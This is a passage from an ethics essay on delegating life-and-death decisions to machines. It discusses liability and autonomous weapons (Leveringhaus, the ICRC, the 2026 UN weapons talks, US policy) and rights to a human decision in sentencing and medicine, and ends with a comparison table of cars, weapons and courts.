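In war, some of the people a machine kills have no right to be spared. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, contrasts judging a killing by the intentions of the person using force with judging it by whether the person killed was liable. On the second view, killing a liable enemy can be permissible even if nobody can be held responsible for it, so responsibility gaps matter less than Sparrow thinks. Leveringhaus also agrees with the just war theorist Michael Walzer that combatants have no claim against intentional attack during the fighting. If so, killing them infringes no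 right, and an army needs no lesser-evil justification for it.

McMahan and other critics of Walzer would not say that every soldier is liable to be killed. Someone defending her town against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose her right not to be killed, even though the law allows the invaders to shoot at her. A weapon that correctly identified her as a soldier and killed her would still have killed someone who was not liable.

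Identification is also difficult. A soldier who surrenders regains his protection as soon as he puts up his hands, and a farmer with a rifle may only be guarding his goats. Leveringhaus thinks machines can reliably distinguish people from objects, but not combatants from civilians, and he finds it hard to see how they ever could. Engineers may eventually prove him wrong, but the task involves understanding what people are doing, not just recognising what they look like. Moral perception therefore matters more for a weapon that targets people than for a car, which has to brake for everyone, or for a weapon that attacks only tanks or incoming missiles.

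Leveringhaus's own objection to autonomous weapons is that a soldier can change her mind just before firing, and if a machine replaces her at that point, nobody can revise the decision to kill. Nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but it lands soon after someone fires it. A drone that circles for six hours may attack long after the reasons for sending it have disappeared. An abort button would help if someone was watching and had time to press it. Leveringhaus does not think this objection shows that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant, and thinks their unpredictability is currently a more serious problem.

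States can pay compensation for deaths that no commander ordered. Leveringhaus describes Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and shot civilians. The United States compensated those affected, and Bales also faced murder charges. If an autonomous weapon had shot the same civilians, and everyone who developed and used it had been careful, the families might have received compensation without anyone being charged.

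### What governments have agreed about weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing further rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

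The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention requires all 128 parties to agree, so a few can hold up the rest. Some observers therefore want countries to consider negotiating elsewhere.

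Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements that such an instrument might contain. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He distinguishes cases where the system chooses a target within a category from cases where the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation. Eggert's definition of autonomised harming makes much the same distinction, since it depends on whether a human has already chosen the victim.

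The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, commented on a July draft of these elements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft would prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and would require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic conditions. But it would not ban weapons that target people, and it had dropped a rule limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wants both the ban and the rule. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary use. A weapon that still treated the bus as a target would kill civilians, a mistake that is much less likely with a warship.

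Supporters of new rules have given reasons similar to Eggert's. Anews reports that before the conference, the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability and whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts' draft also included the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). That principle stops a government from blaming its software, but it does not make anyone culpable when everyone was careful.

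Other reasons concern the amount of harm. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on the wounded and on surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and criminals might obtain the weapons. Better technology could reduce the first risk, though probably not the second. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made a joint appeal that depended less on outcomes. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) quotes them calling the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line". Taken literally, that objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

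The agreement on human control is weaker than it sounds. According to the same United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the experts that it could accept the text only on certain understandings. One was that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. A government that holds this view could endorse human control and still deploy weapons that choose their own targets.

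US policy also allows for such weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each target. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without an act of Congress. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States also made the harm-reduction argument directly, describing how autonomy could reduce civilian casualties.

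The American approach relies on people judging in advance. This is reasonable for a system that defends a warship against missiles, because its operators can foresee most of what it will encounter and have no time to approve each shot. It is much less reasonable for a weapon searching a city for fighters, because the facts that determine who is liable may change after the commander has decided.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

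Susienka's argument that someone must bear the moral weight of a decision is strongest in court, where a judge has time to deliberate and owes the defendant a fair hearing. A court also has to establish whether a defendant is liable to punishment and how much he deserves, whereas an autonomous weapon is supposed to find people who are already liable. A burglar may have lost his right not to be imprisoned for three years but still have a right to have somebody consider whether three years is too long.

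The philosopher John Tasioulas defends a right to a human decision on grounds like these. He contrasts criminal sentencing with medical diagnosis, where a patient with a suspected tumour may care about little besides whether the diagnosis is correct. In sentencing, it also matters how the court reaches its decision. A human judge can take responsibility for a sentence. She is also a fellow citizen of the person she sentences and, unlike a machine, could stand trial herself one day. In the earlier example of two burglars with identical sentences, this reciprocity is part of what Peter receives and Simon does not.

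In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq is sceptical of such a right because human decision-makers are also inaccurate and biased, and their reasons can be just as hard to find out. He thinks many objections to machines are objections to badly designed ones. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would take account of due process, privacy and equality.

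Huq's proposal is attractive where people mainly want an accurate answer and someone can check whether they got one. In sentencing, there is no agreed measure of the correct answer, so it is harder to say what a well-calibrated program would be. His criticism of human judges still matters, and it is another reason to let defendants such as Simon give up the right.

If defendants may choose between a judge and a program, they should have to choose before they see the program's sentence. Otherwise, only those given harsh sentences would ask for a judge, and average sentences would fall even if the program was not too severe. Appeals can also favour defendants, but an appeal court usually has to find something wrong with the original sentence before changing it.

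In current law, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

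The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, since an organisation might have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Even so, Article 22 mostly gives people a way to challenge an automated decision, and does not guarantee them a decision from somebody who has thought about what it means for them.

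Simon could not rely on Article 22 anyway, because a separate EU directive covers data processing in criminal justice. That directive requires member states to prohibit purely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. A legislature could therefore introduce a sentencing program, as long as defendants could have a person review their cases.

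Some medical decisions give people a stronger claim to human judgement than others. When a program reads a woman's scan, she can agree to it beforehand, she expects to benefit, and doctors can often find out later whether it was right. She has little reason to insist that a doctor read it. But when a program decides which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, the patient who is denied it has not agreed to die for the other's sake, and no one can justify the decision to her as being for her own good. Like the town's cyclists, she has a claim to an explanation from someone who can answer for the policy.

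Courts' mistakes are also easier to correct than deaths. An appeal court can free a prisoner and the state can compensate him, though neither can return the years he served. He needs to know the reasons for his sentence to appeal effectively, so a program that could not provide them would be objectionable even if it was usually right.

| | Cars | Weapons | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Almost nobody harmed is liable | Some targets are liable, and the weapon has to tell which | The court has to establish liability to punishment |
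| Time to decide | Often less than a second | From seconds to hours | Days or weeks |
| Relationship | Strangers who share a road | Enemies, and civilians nearby | A judge with a duty to hear this defendant |
| Available rectification | Compensation, but often nobody to blame | Compensation if a state pays, and prosecution if a person is at fault | Appeal, release and compensation, though not the years served |
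| Evidence that machines reduce harm | Good for injuries in one company's fleet, not yet for deaths | Almost none | Little, with no agreed measure of an unjust sentence |
| Weightiest reason against delegation | The rights of people whose risk goes up | The risk of killing people who are not liable, with nobody to answer for it | The defendant's claim to a decision by someone who understands what it means for him |
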